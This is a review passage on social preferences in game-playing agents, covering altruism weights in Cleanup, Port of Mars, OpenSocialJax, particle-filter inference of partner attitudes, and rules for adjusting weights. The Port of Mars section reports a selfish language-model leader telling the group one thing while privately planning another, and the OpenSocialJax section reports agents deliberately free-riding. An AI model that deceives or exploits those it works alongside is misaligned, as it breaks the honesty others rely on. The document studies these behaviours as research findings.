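Wei and colleagues (2022) added a preference for equality to a fixed weight. They trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half of the time. The agents put 30% of the weight on their own reward and 70% on their partner's. Both agents learned to clean in nine runs out of ten. When agents learned from the group's average reward instead, one did all the cleaning and the other harvested in every run. Both kinds of pairs cleaned about equally often, but the pairs with the equality preference collected about 70% more reward (0.31 per step against 0.18) because two cleaners kept the river clean more efficiently than one. In the ordinary version of Cleanup, both agents with the equality preference cleaned in six runs out of ten.

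A strong preference for equality might also protect an agent against a defector. Wei and colleagues' formula, with the settings they chose for Cleanup, is

utility = (0.3 × own reward^0.2 + 0.7 × partner's reward^0.2)^5

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, this agent values cooperating with a defector at 0.7^5 × 5 = 0.84 and defecting at 1, so it defects. It values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 and defecting on one at only 0.01, so it cooperates, which makes it a conditional cooperator. An agent with the same weights but no fairness term would value cooperating with a defector at 3.5 and would let itself be exploited. The fairness term has to be strong enough to prevent this. Wei and colleagues used a milder setting (an exponent of 0.6) in their other game, Harvest, and at that setting cooperating with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 2.76, more than the 1 from defecting.

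The study didn't test this, because every agent trained with a partner that had the same preferences and was learning at the same time. It also reports that its agents tended not to punish free riders, which mattered little when free riders usually went on to become cleaners.

Self-play has the same limitation. An agent with d = 0.5 looks successful against a copy of itself, however badly it would do against a selfish partner. McKee and colleagues avoided pure self-play by drawing groups from a population of 30, but everyone an agent met had trained alongside it. The mixed populations that did best also had few or no selfish members, since an agent below 50° is very rare when the mean is 75° and the standard deviation is 7.5°. A high score in such a population indicates that considerate agents do well together, but it is weak evidence of how they would do with an outsider.

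### Language models told how much to care

Language models made it easy to put very different orientations in one group, since a researcher can assign each agent an angle in the prompt. Slumbers and colleagues did this in Port of Mars, a game in which five residents of a settlement depend on the same infrastructure. The infrastructure's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round. Each player gets ten time blocks a round to spend on restoring health, at one point per block, or on resources they can trade and turn into points for themselves. If health reaches zero, everyone dies and nobody wins.

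The five players had angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°, and Gemini 1.5 Flash played all of them for nine rounds. The −15° player averaged about 10 points and the 60° player about 4. Keeping health steady takes 25 blocks a round, or five per player, before any random events. The −15° player contributed about three and the 60° player about seven, so the most considerate player made up for the least considerate one's shortfall. Some cards also let players gain points by damaging the settlement. The −15° player used these cards at 60% of its opportunities, and the 60° player at 20%.

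The group as a whole benefited, with 81% of settlements surviving. High-angle players had usually invested less in the settlements that collapsed. This makes the 60° player's position more like the snowdrift game than the prisoner's dilemma. The player earns much less than its companions, but if it stopped contributing, everyone might end up with nothing. When Slumbers and colleagues replaced the 30° player with one at −30°, groups did worse on health, equality and average points.

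Low-angle players also benefited from talking. In some games, Slumbers and colleagues made one player the leader. Settlements survived least often when the leader was at 30° or 60°. They suggest that considerate leaders were already giving nearly all they could, while selfish leaders could persuade others to give more. In one example, a −15° leader told the group that the port's health came first, then privately planned to spend as little as possible on it.

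The labels may matter more than the exact angles. The prompt told each player which angles count as altruistic or competitive, and players described only as selfish or as cooperative, with no angle, had a similar gap in points, 8.8 against 3.7.

Saponara and colleagues (2026) tested how closely conditioned models match people in the Centipede Game, where the pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 a turn, and whoever takes it gets 75%. Giving the models real participants' Slider answers reduced their average distance from human behaviour by 36% when the game ended in an equal split, and by 25% when it ended with nothing for either player. In the second version, however, random play was still closer to human behaviour than six of the eight models were.

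Saponara and colleagues asked each model what it would do at each turn but did not have two models play each other, so no model could gain at another's expense. In actual play, a player who passes up 150 at the fifth turn gets only 60 if its partner takes the pot at the sixth. The prompt gave the models no way to find out whether the partner would do so.

### Letting others clean

Language models can also divide into contributors and free riders without being assigned an orientation. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) built new versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, such as which pair of tools removes which kind of waste. Five agents play the same map for five trials of up to 400 steps. The prompt makes each agent's score depend only on what it eats, and each agent keeps written notes from one trial to the next.

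Guo and colleagues first put five copies of the same model together. For seven of the eight models, cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents over the trials. With Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4, this looked like division of labour, because the teams kept cleaning and their returns held up. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and two open models, both the total amount of cleaning and the returns fell. The agents' notes show how this happened. One GPT-6 Sol agent, which had eaten 10 apples in the first trial and 15 in the second without clearing any waste, recorded which agents had been cleaning and added, "Let them clean while I harvest."

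They then put five different models in one team. In the cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Claude kept cleaning even after noting that one agent never did. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Claude's return was far lower than it had been among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned the least gained the most.

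In the harvesting game, Claude left apples to regrow when it played with copies of itself. Among the other models, it concluded in its notes that "Apples held back mostly go to others" and began picking apples before they could regrow. Its return dropped to the level of the others, and the mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as the weaker teams did. One worker can keep the apples growing in the cleaning game, but one restrained player can't save the orchard in the harvesting game and only leaves more apples for the others.

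Guo and colleagues also measured this difference directly by telling some copies of GPT-6 Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about themselves, and varying the number of each. In the harvesting game, a selfish copy earned more than a considerate one no matter how many of the others were considerate. In the cleaning game, a selfish copy earned more when its four companions were all considerate, but a lone considerate copy among four selfish ones earned more than the members of an entirely selfish team, because no apples grew for an all-selfish team. The instruction to care therefore raised a copy's own earnings in the cleaning game only when no other copy would clean. Each comparison used three maps, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

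### Do people exploit considerate machines?

Most considerate agents would eventually interact with human strangers. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with AI agents than with humans when doing so served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI. The abstract published by the NOMIS Foundation describes nine experiments using four classic social dilemmas and a new game about reciprocity.

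People trusted the machine and took advantage of it anyway, so greater reliability might make things worse. If they had defected out of distrust, a considerate agent could have won them over by proving reliable. Senior author Ophelia Deroy argues in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people who realise a robot will cooperate no matter what they do will use it for their own benefit. Any agent above both thresholds cooperates whatever its partner does.

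The effect varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran two classic games in the United States and Japan. Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while Japanese participants treated both alike. A fixed weight that is safe with one group of users may therefore be harmful with another.

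A considerate agent may benefit when people can choose their partners. McKee, Bai and Fiske trained selfish (0°) and considerate (45°) agents in Coins, a game where a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but the partner loses 2 points if the coin is in the partner's colour. They then had 501 people play with the agents in three studies. In the first study, people rated the considerate agents as warmer and preferred them to the selfish ones. They also preferred a selfish agent whose moves the researchers had scrambled half of the time to a selfish agent that played well, presumably because the scrambled agent took fewer of their coins. In the last study, people could play another round with the same agent or play alone, and their impressions of the agent predicted this choice better than their scores did.

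However, being chosen does not protect a 45° agent once the round starts. Taking one of the person's coins is a net loss in the reward it was trained on, even after the person has taken ten of its coins, so it has no reason to retaliate.

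## How can an agent infer how much its partner cares?

An agent can estimate how much its partner cares from the trade-offs the partner accepts. Suppose the partner has to choose between a split that gives it 5 points and the agent 4, and one that gives it 6 points and the agent nothing. A partner that maximises own reward + a × agent's reward prefers the first split only if 5 + 4a > 6, which means a > 0.25.

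One generous choice proves little, because partners make mistakes. A standard way to allow for this is logistic choice noise, which makes mistakes more likely when the partner values the two options almost equally:

chance of the generous split = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 4a))

A selfish partner (a = 0) picks the generous split 27% of the time, and a considerate partner (a = 1) picks it 95% of the time. If the agent initially considers the two types equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of a = 1 of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27) = 0.78 after one generous choice and 0.93 after two. A selfish choice is stronger evidence here, since a selfish partner makes it 73% of the time and a considerate one only 5%. A single selfish choice after the two generous ones lowers the probability to 0.45.

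These numbers depend on how noisy the agent assumes its partner to be. If the agent assumes a much more consistent partner by tripling the exponent, one generous choice raises the probability to 0.95. If it divides the exponent by five, the same choice raises the probability only to 0.59.

The agent also learns little from this choice about how large *a* is once it exceeds 0.25. A partner with a = 0.5 picks the generous split 73% of the time, not far from the 95% for a = 1. To tell these partners apart, the agent needs to see a choice that requires a larger sacrifice for each point it gains. For example, taking 5 points instead of 8 so that the agent gains 4 is worth it to the partner only if a > 0.75. The Slider Measure uses six different trade-offs for the same reason.

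### A particle filter for games without labels

In most games, the partner's choice also depends on what it expects the agent to do. Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, built an estimator for this harder case. The two players play a new random game each time, with 16 moves each and payoffs between 0 and 1 that both can see. No move is labelled "cooperate", so a strategy like tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, can't be used.

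Damer and Gini assume that the partner adjusts the payoffs for its own attitude and its guess at the agent's, then draws its move from a Nash equilibrium of the modified game. The agent therefore has to jointly estimate the partner's attitude, the partner's belief about the agent's attitude, and how the partner picks an equilibrium. The choice of equilibrium matters because a random game of this size has about eight (Damer and Gini, 2008).

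No formula turns an observed move into probabilities for the attitude, the belief and the method, so Damer and Gini use a particle filter. It represents a probability distribution by a large set of weighted guesses, called particles. Each particle holds one value for each of the three.

1. The agent draws 400 particles. Attitude and belief come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all methods are equally likely. Each particle starts with a weight of 1/400.
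2. After each game, the agent computes the effective number of particles, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. This is 400 when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.
3. If the effective number is above 200, the agent solves the modified game for each particle. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability that the particle gave to the partner's actual move.
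4. If the effective number has fallen below 200, the agent draws a new set of particles in proportion to the old weights. It adds random noise to each new particle's attitude and belief and sometimes switches its method. It keeps the result with a probability equal to the chance that the new particle gives to the latest move.

The noise in the last step has a standard deviation of 400^(−1/6), or about 0.37, times the current spread of the particles. As the particles move closer together, the noise shrinks and the search narrows. The noise also keeps copies of a successful particle from all landing on the same point. The 2008 version adjusted the noise using a lookup table, which the agent could build only if it knew in advance what kinds of games it would play. The later version doesn't need the table.

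*Learning to Cooperate in Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2010) tested the filter against partners that never change. After 10 to 20 games, the agent earned nearly as much as one that knew the partner's attitude, belief and method from the start. After 100 games it still misidentified the partner's method about 12% of the time, but this did little harm, because for some attitudes and beliefs the method doesn't affect the partner's moves.

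### Partners that drift or change suddenly

An adaptive agent needs to update its estimate as its partner changes, especially if the partner is adaptive too. Damer and Gini tested two kinds of change over sequences of 100 games.

In the first test, the partner's attitude and belief drifted by a small random amount after every game. The standard deviation of each step ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, on the attitude scale from −1 to 1. Accuracy fell slowly as the drift grew. Even at 0.5, where the attitude typically moves by a quarter of the scale between games, the agent's predictions were about as good as naming the partner's exact move 55% of the time. A random guess among the 16 moves would be right 6% of the time. The agent's payoffs also remained high.

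In the second test, the partner's attitude and belief stayed constant except for a fixed probability per game that new random values would replace them. This could represent a partner that changes its mind when some limit is reached, or a stranger who takes its place without notice. The filter did much worse in this test, and it learned nothing once the reset probability exceeded 0.05 per game. At 0.05, a partner lasts 20 games on average, about as long as the filter needs to learn a partner that never changes, and at 0.25 it lasts only four.

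When Damer and Gini combined drift with occasional resets, prediction errors were large, but the agent still earned more than one that didn't learn. They infer from this that the filter could follow more sophisticated partners by treating their changes as random. That remains a conjecture, since a partner that chooses when to turn selfish could do so when the agent's estimate of it is most favourable.

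### Why the same move fits many attitudes

How much an agent can learn about its partner from a move depends on the game. Damer and Gini found that the estimate of the partner's attitude converges very quickly when each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. In such games, the partner's moves depend only on its attitude, not on its beliefs or its choice of equilibrium. The opening example, where only the partner chooses, is one such game.

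In some games, the agent can't infer its partner's attitude because the partner would make the same choices regardless. If the agent's payoff is always the opposite of the partner's, the partner's weighted reward is (1 − a) × its own payoff, and every attitude a below 1 leads to the same choice. If their payoffs are always identical, the weighted reward is (1 + a) × the partner's own payoff, and attitude again makes no difference. Damer and Gini found that the parameters were also harder to learn when the payoffs were close to one of these extremes, although the agent still predicted its partner's moves well.

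The number of available moves has a similar effect. When a partner picks one of 16 moves, the agent can also learn what it wants from the 15 it turned down. In games with two moves, the agent predicted its partner very well but estimated its attitude poorly. With 32 moves, the estimate was good, but the predictions were worse and the computation took too long to be practical. An agent can therefore predict its partner well while misjudging its attitude, and it may discover the error only when they play a different game.

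The prisoner's dilemma is a particularly bad test because it has only two moves. Damer and Gini point out that the agent can't tell a hostile partner from a quite cooperative one with an attitude of 0.5, because both are below the cooperation threshold of 0.67. This holds only if the partner expects the agent to cooperate. If it expects the agent to defect, a partner with an attitude of 0.5 cooperates, because it is above the tolerance threshold of 0.25.

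| Partner's attitude | Move if it expects cooperation | Move if it expects defection |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | defects | defects |
| 0 | defects | defects |
| 0.5 | defects | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates |

If the agent doesn't know what its partner expects, it can infer from one cooperative move only that the partner's attitude is probably above 0.25, and from one defection only that it is probably below 0.67. These ranges overlap, and repeating the same game with the same expectations doesn't narrow them. The agent learns more if it changes what the partner expects or if the payoffs change.

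### Separating what a partner wants from how much it cares

So far the agent has known its partner's payoffs. Outside simple games, it often has to infer them too. A cook who rushes a colleague's dish to the table may care about the colleague, or may just like delivering food. Watching the cook with a second colleague who doesn't mind whether the dish gets delivered would help separate the two explanations.

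In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) apply this idea using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. They assume that each agent maximises its own intrinsic reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. For two agents, λ is the attitude *a*.

Observing a single group provably leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous, even if the observer already knows every λ. An observer who sees each agent in two different groups can recover λ, and can recover the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. If the estimate of λ were wrong, the observer could compensate in one group by adjusting its estimates of the agents' intrinsic rewards. The other group would require a different adjustment, so no single set of rewards would fit both. The proof requires the companions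 in the two groups to behave differently enough that the agent's own actions have different consequences. It also assumes that the agents play a noisy version of a Nash equilibrium and know each other's intrinsic rewards.

Villin and Dimitrakakis's preferred algorithm drops the equilibrium assumption. It first infers which policies could have produced the observed behaviour, then gives more weight to rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. They tested it on random three-player games with 512 states, using 200 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the average error for λ was 0.024 when the runs covered four groups and 0.352 when the same number of runs covered one group.

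The benefit was smaller for a second algorithm, which assumes that the agents play the noisy equilibrium. Its error was 0.040 with four groups and 0.059 with one. The recorded agents were playing such an equilibrium, so the test favoured this algorithm. The algorithm was also less reliable in four-player games.

In a cooking game, three slightly antisocial chefs (λ between −0.25 and 0) worked in pairs. The observer's error was 0.008 when it saw all three pairs and 0.076 when it saw only one. Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the estimated rewards to build AI partners whose level of altruism they could set. When the estimates came from one of the rival methods, making the AI partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was acting on a wrong estimate of what the chef wanted.

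The method assumes that an agent's λ is the same toward everyone. No single λ describes an adaptive partner that cares a lot about a generous companion and not at all about a selfish one. Its behaviour would change between groups partly because its λ had changed, but the algorithm would have to attribute that part of the change to something else. The method also needs far more data than the particle filter, so it suits an analyst who studies recordings better than an agent that has to judge a new partner within a few moves. Villin and Dimitrakakis list learning agents and altruism that depends on past events as subjects for future work.

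### Reading consideration from speed in traffic

Road users have only seconds to judge each other. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to bring social preferences into automated driving. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) cites it for the view that road users coordinate through their preferences over each other's outcomes, without working out an equilibrium.

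In the 2026 study, 96 people took turns to control a pedestrian or a vehicle on crossing paths, by speeding up or slowing down. Each player started with 50 points and lost some for every change of speed. The first to cross gained 50. In a collision, both lost their points, and the vehicle's player was fined 100 and the pedestrian's 150. A crossing lasted about six seconds, and the researchers computed both players' angles throughout from their speeds:

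tan(angle) = e^(other's average speed − own average speed − (own current speed − typical speed))

Pedestrian speeds count double to make them comparable with vehicle speeds. If both players have travelled at the same average speed so far, a player now moving at the typical speed has an angle of 45°. Moving 1 metre per second slower than the typical speed raises the angle to 70°, and moving 1 metre per second faster lowers it to 20°.

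In the smoothest of the 3,456 crossings between people, the two angles quickly came to add up to about 90°, because one player pressed ahead while the other gave way. In crossings that ended in a collision, the sum stayed below 90°. The researchers put this finding in a language model's prompt, along with advice to make the outcome predictable early and to respect whichever player had the better starting position. Language models are too slow to play in real time, so they trained a small network to copy the model's decisions. When 24 new participants played with this network, each pair's combined score was 43% higher than in games between people. The tests with people didn't isolate how much of this gain came from the finding about the angles.

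The angle is quick to compute, but it measures yielding. A pedestrian who slows down may care about the driver, or may be afraid of losing 150 points. The study includes an example of the second motive, in which the researchers told several language models to put avoiding a collision ahead of crossing first, and the models became more timid than people. The formula would rate this behaviour as altruistic, although the instruction was about collisions and not the other player's score.

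### Predicting a partner without caring about it

Even a perfect estimate is of limited use to an agent that cannot change its own weight. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) tested this over 100 rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. Their agents use active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that should bring about the outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. These agents prefer a weighted reward with a fixed d, and get a small bonus for moves likely to reveal the partner's d.

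Each agent uses a particle filter to estimate four things about its partner: a general bias toward cooperating, a tendency to reciprocate, how consistently it acts, and its weight d. In the model, the partner is more likely to cooperate the larger this sum is:

bias + reciprocity term + 5d − 1 − p

Here p is the partner's estimate of the chance that the agent will cooperate. Without the bias and the reciprocity term, the sum is zero at the tolerance threshold (d = 0.2) if the partner expects defection, and at the cooperation threshold (d = 0.4) if it expects cooperation.

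The formula also has an identification problem, because only bias + 5d affects the prediction. A partner whose bias is 0.5 higher and whose weight d is 0.1 lower behaves the same way, so the agent can't tell the two apart however many rounds they play. Its estimate of d therefore depends on its initial assumptions. This doesn't hurt its predictions, but it would matter if the agent set its own weight to match that estimate.

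An agent that plans ahead can also seem to care more about its partner than it does. Albarracin and colleagues had an agent with d = 0.3 play against tit-for-tat. It cooperated 47% of the time when it considered only the current round, and 95% of the time when it also considered the next round, because it predicted that tit-for-tat would cooperate in return. Its d was the same in both cases, but an observer who judged it by its cooperation alone would have thought it cared much more in the second.

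Albarracin and colleagues ran the same agents with and without the particle filter to find out what inference adds. Without the filter, the agents used a simpler prediction based on past moves. The table shows how often both players cooperated.

| Agent's weight | Partner's weight | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 11.7% | 13.7% |
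| 0.4 | 0.7 | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |

Albarracin and colleagues call the benefit modest, which is fair when the partner's weight is 0.7, but the gain is much larger when both weights are 0.3 or 0.4. Their suggestion that recognising a cooperative partner makes cooperation easier conflicts with their own formula. Applied to the agent, the formula gives it less reason to cooperate the more confident it is that its partner will. The gain may instead come from the bonus for informative moves, which they didn't test separately, or from agents learning that their partners are less cooperative than they had assumed.

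The figures near the thresholds are also uncertain. In another experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same settings, an agent with a weight of 0.2 and a partner with 0.7 reached mutual cooperation in 49% of rounds with the filter off, compared with 1.8% in the table. An agent with a weight of 0.2 is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if it expects its partner to defect, and prefers to defect if it expects cooperation, so the agents in the two experiments may have made different predictions about the same partner.

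The results are much clearer away from the thresholds. Two agents with d = 0 never cooperated with each other, even with the filter on. Albarracin and colleagues also matched an agent with d = 0.6, which is above both thresholds, with a partner that always defects. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, so it earned nothing while its partner earned 5 points a round. A better estimator wouldn't have helped, because no prediction could have changed the agent's move. Albarracin and colleagues say the missing step is to let the agent's own weight depend on its estimate of the partner's, but they have not implemented it.

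## By what rule should an agent change its own weight?

An agent that has estimated how much its partner cares about its payoff still needs a rule for using that estimate to set its own weight on the partner's payoff. A good rule would lead two considerate agents to cooperate without letting either lose much to a selfish partner. Researchers have proposed setting the weight slightly above the partner's, averaging the two players' weights, comparing their earnings, and caring only about partners who follow the same rule.

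The standard prisoner's dilemma is a useful test of all these rules. With the weight in attitude form, an agent cooperates with a cooperator only if its weight is above 0.67, but it cooperates even with a defector if its weight is above 0.25.

### Care slightly more than the partner does

Damer and Gini's agent uses its particle filter to estimate the partner's attitude, then sets its own a little higher:

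own attitude = estimated partner attitude + 0.1, kept between 0 and 1

Suppose two such agents start at 0, estimate each other perfectly and update at the same time. Each sees 0 and moves to 0.1, then sees 0.1 and moves to 0.2. After ten updates, both are at 1 and weigh each other's payoffs equally with their own. If the partner is selfish, its attitude stays at 0 and the agent stays at 0.1. The agent will give up at most 0.1 points for each point the partner gains. This is too little to make it cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so it loses nothing.

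In simulations with pairs of these agents, Damer and Gini replaced the 0.1 with values from −0.5 to 0.5. Every value of zero or more led to cooperation and higher payoffs. The result for zero is surprising, because two agents that start at 0 and match each other exactly should stay there. Noise in the estimates may explain it, because the floor at 0 removes only the errors on the low side, which pushes attitudes up on average. Damer and Gini chose 0.1 because it limits the possible loss and is still enough for full cooperation. They suggest that a later version could calculate the amount from the game and the agent's uncertainty about its partner.

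The floor exists because revenge lowers the agent's own score. Without the floor, the agent would respond to a partner at −0.5 with an attitude of −0.4, and would give up as much as 0.4 points of its own to take one point from the partner.

The ceiling prevents two agents from competing to be generous. Suppose each can give up 3 points so that the other gains 2. At an attitude of 2, the gift is worth 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 to the giver, so both give and each ends up one point worse off. At an attitude of 1, it is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so neither gives.

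The climb from 0 to 1 also depends on playing varied games. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent with any attitude below 0.25 defects, so when an agent goes from 0.1 to 0.2, its partner sees the same move and has no reason to raise its estimate of that agent's attitude. Two agents that began at 0 could defect on each other forever. Damer and Gini's agents play random games, some of which offer a choice where the agent gives up, for example, 0.15 points for each point its partner gains. An agent at 0.1 turns this down and an agent at 0.2 accepts it, so the partner can see the change.

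Even with perfect estimates, the agents run into trouble in the prisoner's dilemma as their weights rise. While both weights are between 0.3 and 0.6, each agent prefers to defect on a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, so mutual cooperation isn't stable until they reach 0.7. The result is worse if the partner stays at 0.6, because the agent moves to 0.7 and always cooperates, while the partner defects and gets 5 points a round to the agent's 0. Any constant partner between about 0.57 and 0.67 can exploit the agent like this, because the extra 0.1 puts the agent above the threshold for always cooperating while the partner is still below it.

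### Two weights that depend on each other

Damer and Gini's rule makes each agent's attitude depend on the other's current attitude, which creates a loop. If two agents match each other, any shared value satisfies both rules. If each aims to be 0.1 above the other, no pair of values satisfies both rules unless attitudes are capped at 1, in which case both must equal 1.

A similar problem arises when players care about each other's satisfaction, not just each other's payoffs. Damer and Gini trace it to a 1958 model by S. Valavanis and credit N. Frohlich with pointing out that such preferences can be ill-defined. Suppose two players get 3 points each, and each one's satisfaction is its own payoff plus *a* times the other's satisfaction. Both then have a satisfaction of 3/(1 − a), which is 6 at a = 0.5 and 30 at a = 0.9, and at a = 1 there is no solution. Frohlich's remedy was to have each player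 care about the other's payoff instead of its satisfaction, and all the weighted rewards described so far are defined this way.

A loop does no harm if each agent also has something constant to return to. Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker (2018), in *Towards Decision Support in Reciprocation*, study agents that react to each other's last action, where a higher number means a more helpful action. One kind of agent mixes its partner's last action with its own unchanging kindness:

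next action = (1 − r) × own kindness + r × partner's last action

Two agents with r = 0.5 and kindness 0 and 0.5 start with actions equal to their kindness. Both then act at 0.25, and next at 0.125 and 0.375. The swings keep shrinking, and the actions converge to 1/6 and 1/3. Polevoy and colleagues prove that two agents of this kind always converge unless both have r = 1. In that case each copies the other's last action, so if one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, they swap moves forever.

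Damer and Gini's rule is close to the r = 1 case. It has no constant kindness to pull the agent back, so it relies on the floor and ceiling instead.

### Mix both players' baselines

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, avoids the loop by using each player's baseline altruism, a permanent trait between −1 and 1:

attitude toward partner = (own baseline + λ × partner's baseline) / (1 + λ)

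The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the partner's character matters. At λ = 0, a player has the same attitude toward everyone. Baselines don't depend on each other, so the formula always gives one answer.

Levine designed the formula to explain how people behave in experiments, starting with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, demands a share of $10, and the other, the responder, either accepts the rest or rejects the deal, leaving both with nothing. Levine used data from the last round of experiments in four countries, in which 28% of proposers demanded about $5, 52% about $6 and 20% about $7 or more. Responders rejected 35% of the highest demands.

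A constant attitude can't account for both the demands and the rejections. A responder who gives up $3 to cost the proposer $7 must have an attitude of −3/7 (−0.43) or lower. The rejection rate implies that the middle group of players, who demand $6 themselves, have an attitude of exactly −3/7. But with that attitude, they should prefer demanding $7 to demanding $6, because the two demands are worth 3.71 and 3.43 to them, allowing for rejections.

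Levine's formula resolves this by letting a greedy demand reveal something about the proposer. He sets λ at 0.45 and the baselines at −0.9 for the spiteful group and −0.22 for the middle group. A middle player who sees a $7 demand infers that the proposer is spiteful, and the player's attitude becomes

(−0.22 + 0.45 × −0.9) / 1.45 = −0.43

which is just low enough to make rejecting worthwhile. The same player is less hostile when proposing to a stranger, and so demands only $6. Other values would also fit. Levine found workable combinations with λ between 0.35 and 0.49, and proved that there are none below 0.22 or above 0.58.

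Levine estimated a baseline of 0.29 for the altruistic group from the last move of a Centipede Game. The formula gives this group an attitude of 0.29 toward each other, 0.13 toward the middle group and −0.08 toward the spiteful group. He used these numbers to predict the earlier moves of the game without adjusting any parameters. Players' choices cost them about 1.5 cents a game compared with the best choices under his model, and about 14.5 cents compared with the best choices for selfish players.

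The baselines themselves are harder to believe. They imply that 72% of people would pay to make a stranger poorer, while most people who take the Slider Measure give up some of their own money to make a stranger richer. Attitudes could still depend on the partner, since that doesn't require the baselines to be so low.

As a rule for an artificial agent, the formula has a more serious weakness. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, no setting both produces cooperation between copies of an agent and protects the agent from a selfish partner. An agent's attitude toward a copy of itself equals its baseline, so copies cooperate only if their baseline is above 0.67. A selfish partner has a baseline of 0, so the agent's attitude toward it is the agent's own baseline divided by 1 + λ. Even with λ at its maximum of 1, an agent with a baseline above 0.67 has an attitude above 0.33 toward a selfish partner,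 which exceeds the 0.25 at which an agent lets a defector exploit it.

The formula does better in milder games. With λ = 1, it can do both when the reward for mutual cooperation is above 3.33, whereas a constant linear weight needs a reward above 4.

The agent also has to infer its partner's baseline, which a partner following the same formula doesn't show directly. With λ = 1, a partner with a baseline of 0 has an attitude of 0.35 toward an agent with a baseline of 0.7. The agent has to recognise that its partner's kindness is partly a response to its own.

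### Do people's orientations shift with the partner?

*Reciprocity as an individual difference* (Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy, 2013; published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2016) measured how much people change their SVO when they learn about the other person. First, 148 people chose one of four ways to divide money with a stranger: competitive, individualistic, prosocial or altruistic. They didn't know that anyone would see their choice, so they had no reason to fake generosity.

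Another 148 people then took the Slider Measure five times, once for an unknown person and once for each of four people who had made different choices. The last column shows how many points they would give up, on average, for the other person to gain one point. Ackermann and colleagues calculated it from the tangent of the angle, so it is approximate.

| Other person's choice | Average SVO angle | Points paid per point given |
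|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 21.1° | 0.42 |
| Competitive | 12.4° | 0.25 |
| Individualistic | 17.7° | 0.35 |
| Prosocial | 28.7° | 0.58 |
| Altruistic | 28.5° | not given |

Prosocial people mostly reacted to competitive partners, and individualistic or competitive people mostly reacted to prosocial and altruistic ones. Levine's formula predicts this pattern. It moves a player's attitude from their own baseline toward the partner's by λ/(1 + λ) of the gap, so the largest shifts should occur between people who differ most. The formula also predicts a stronger response to altruists than to prosocials, which Ackermann and colleagues did not find.

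Individuals differed widely. About 10% didn't change, which corresponds to λ = 0, and a few became kinder or less kind toward everyone. A desire for equal payoffs doesn't seem to explain the shifts. Someone with this motive would answer a competitive choice with an equally competitive one, but only one of 38 inequality-averse participants did so.

An agent would be poorly protected against exploitation if a designer copied these averages into it. People were less generous to an individualist than to a stranger, but they were still willing to pay more than four fifths as much. An agent with a weight of 0.35 is still above the threshold at which a defector can exploit it in the prisoner's dilemma.

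### Care more when ahead, less when behind

The agent in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *SA-IGA*, doesn't estimate its partner's attitude at all. It compares what it earns with the average for the group. The name stands for socially-aware infinitesimal gradient ascent, a method that changes the agent's chance of cooperating in tiny steps, always in the direction that raises its weighted reward. The agent puts a weight w on the group's average payoff and adjusts w as it learns:

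new w = old w + step size × (own payoff − average payoff), kept between 0 and 1

For two players d = w/2, so the thresholds from the prisoner's dilemma double when expressed in w. When both cooperate, both earn 3, which is also the average, so neither weight changes. The agents keep cooperating if w is above 0.8 (d above 0.4). When both defect, both earn 1 and the weights again stay the same. Defection is stable if w is below 0.4 (d below 0.2). For w between 0.4 and 0.8, Zhang and colleagues find only unstable resting points, so the slightest disturbance drives the pair away from them.

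SA-PGA is a practical version that learns the payoffs from experience, so the agent only has to see its own reward and the group average. Zhang and colleagues started pairs of these agents at w = 0.85, just above the threshold for stable cooperation, with 20 random starting policies. All the pairs learned to cooperate, which would not have been assured with a lower starting weight.

In 100 random games with two players and two actions, where each player's payoffs are the ranks 1 to 4, pairs of SA-PGA agents earned a joint total of 7.24 on average. Pairs using CJAL, an earlier algorithm designed for mutual cooperation, earned 6.50, and pairs using WoLF, which aims for a Nash equilibrium, earned 6.54. The gap matters more than the totals because the sample must have contained unusually many games in which the players' interests agree. If all rankings were equally likely, even perfectly coordinated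 players would average only 6.875.

#### Against selfish players

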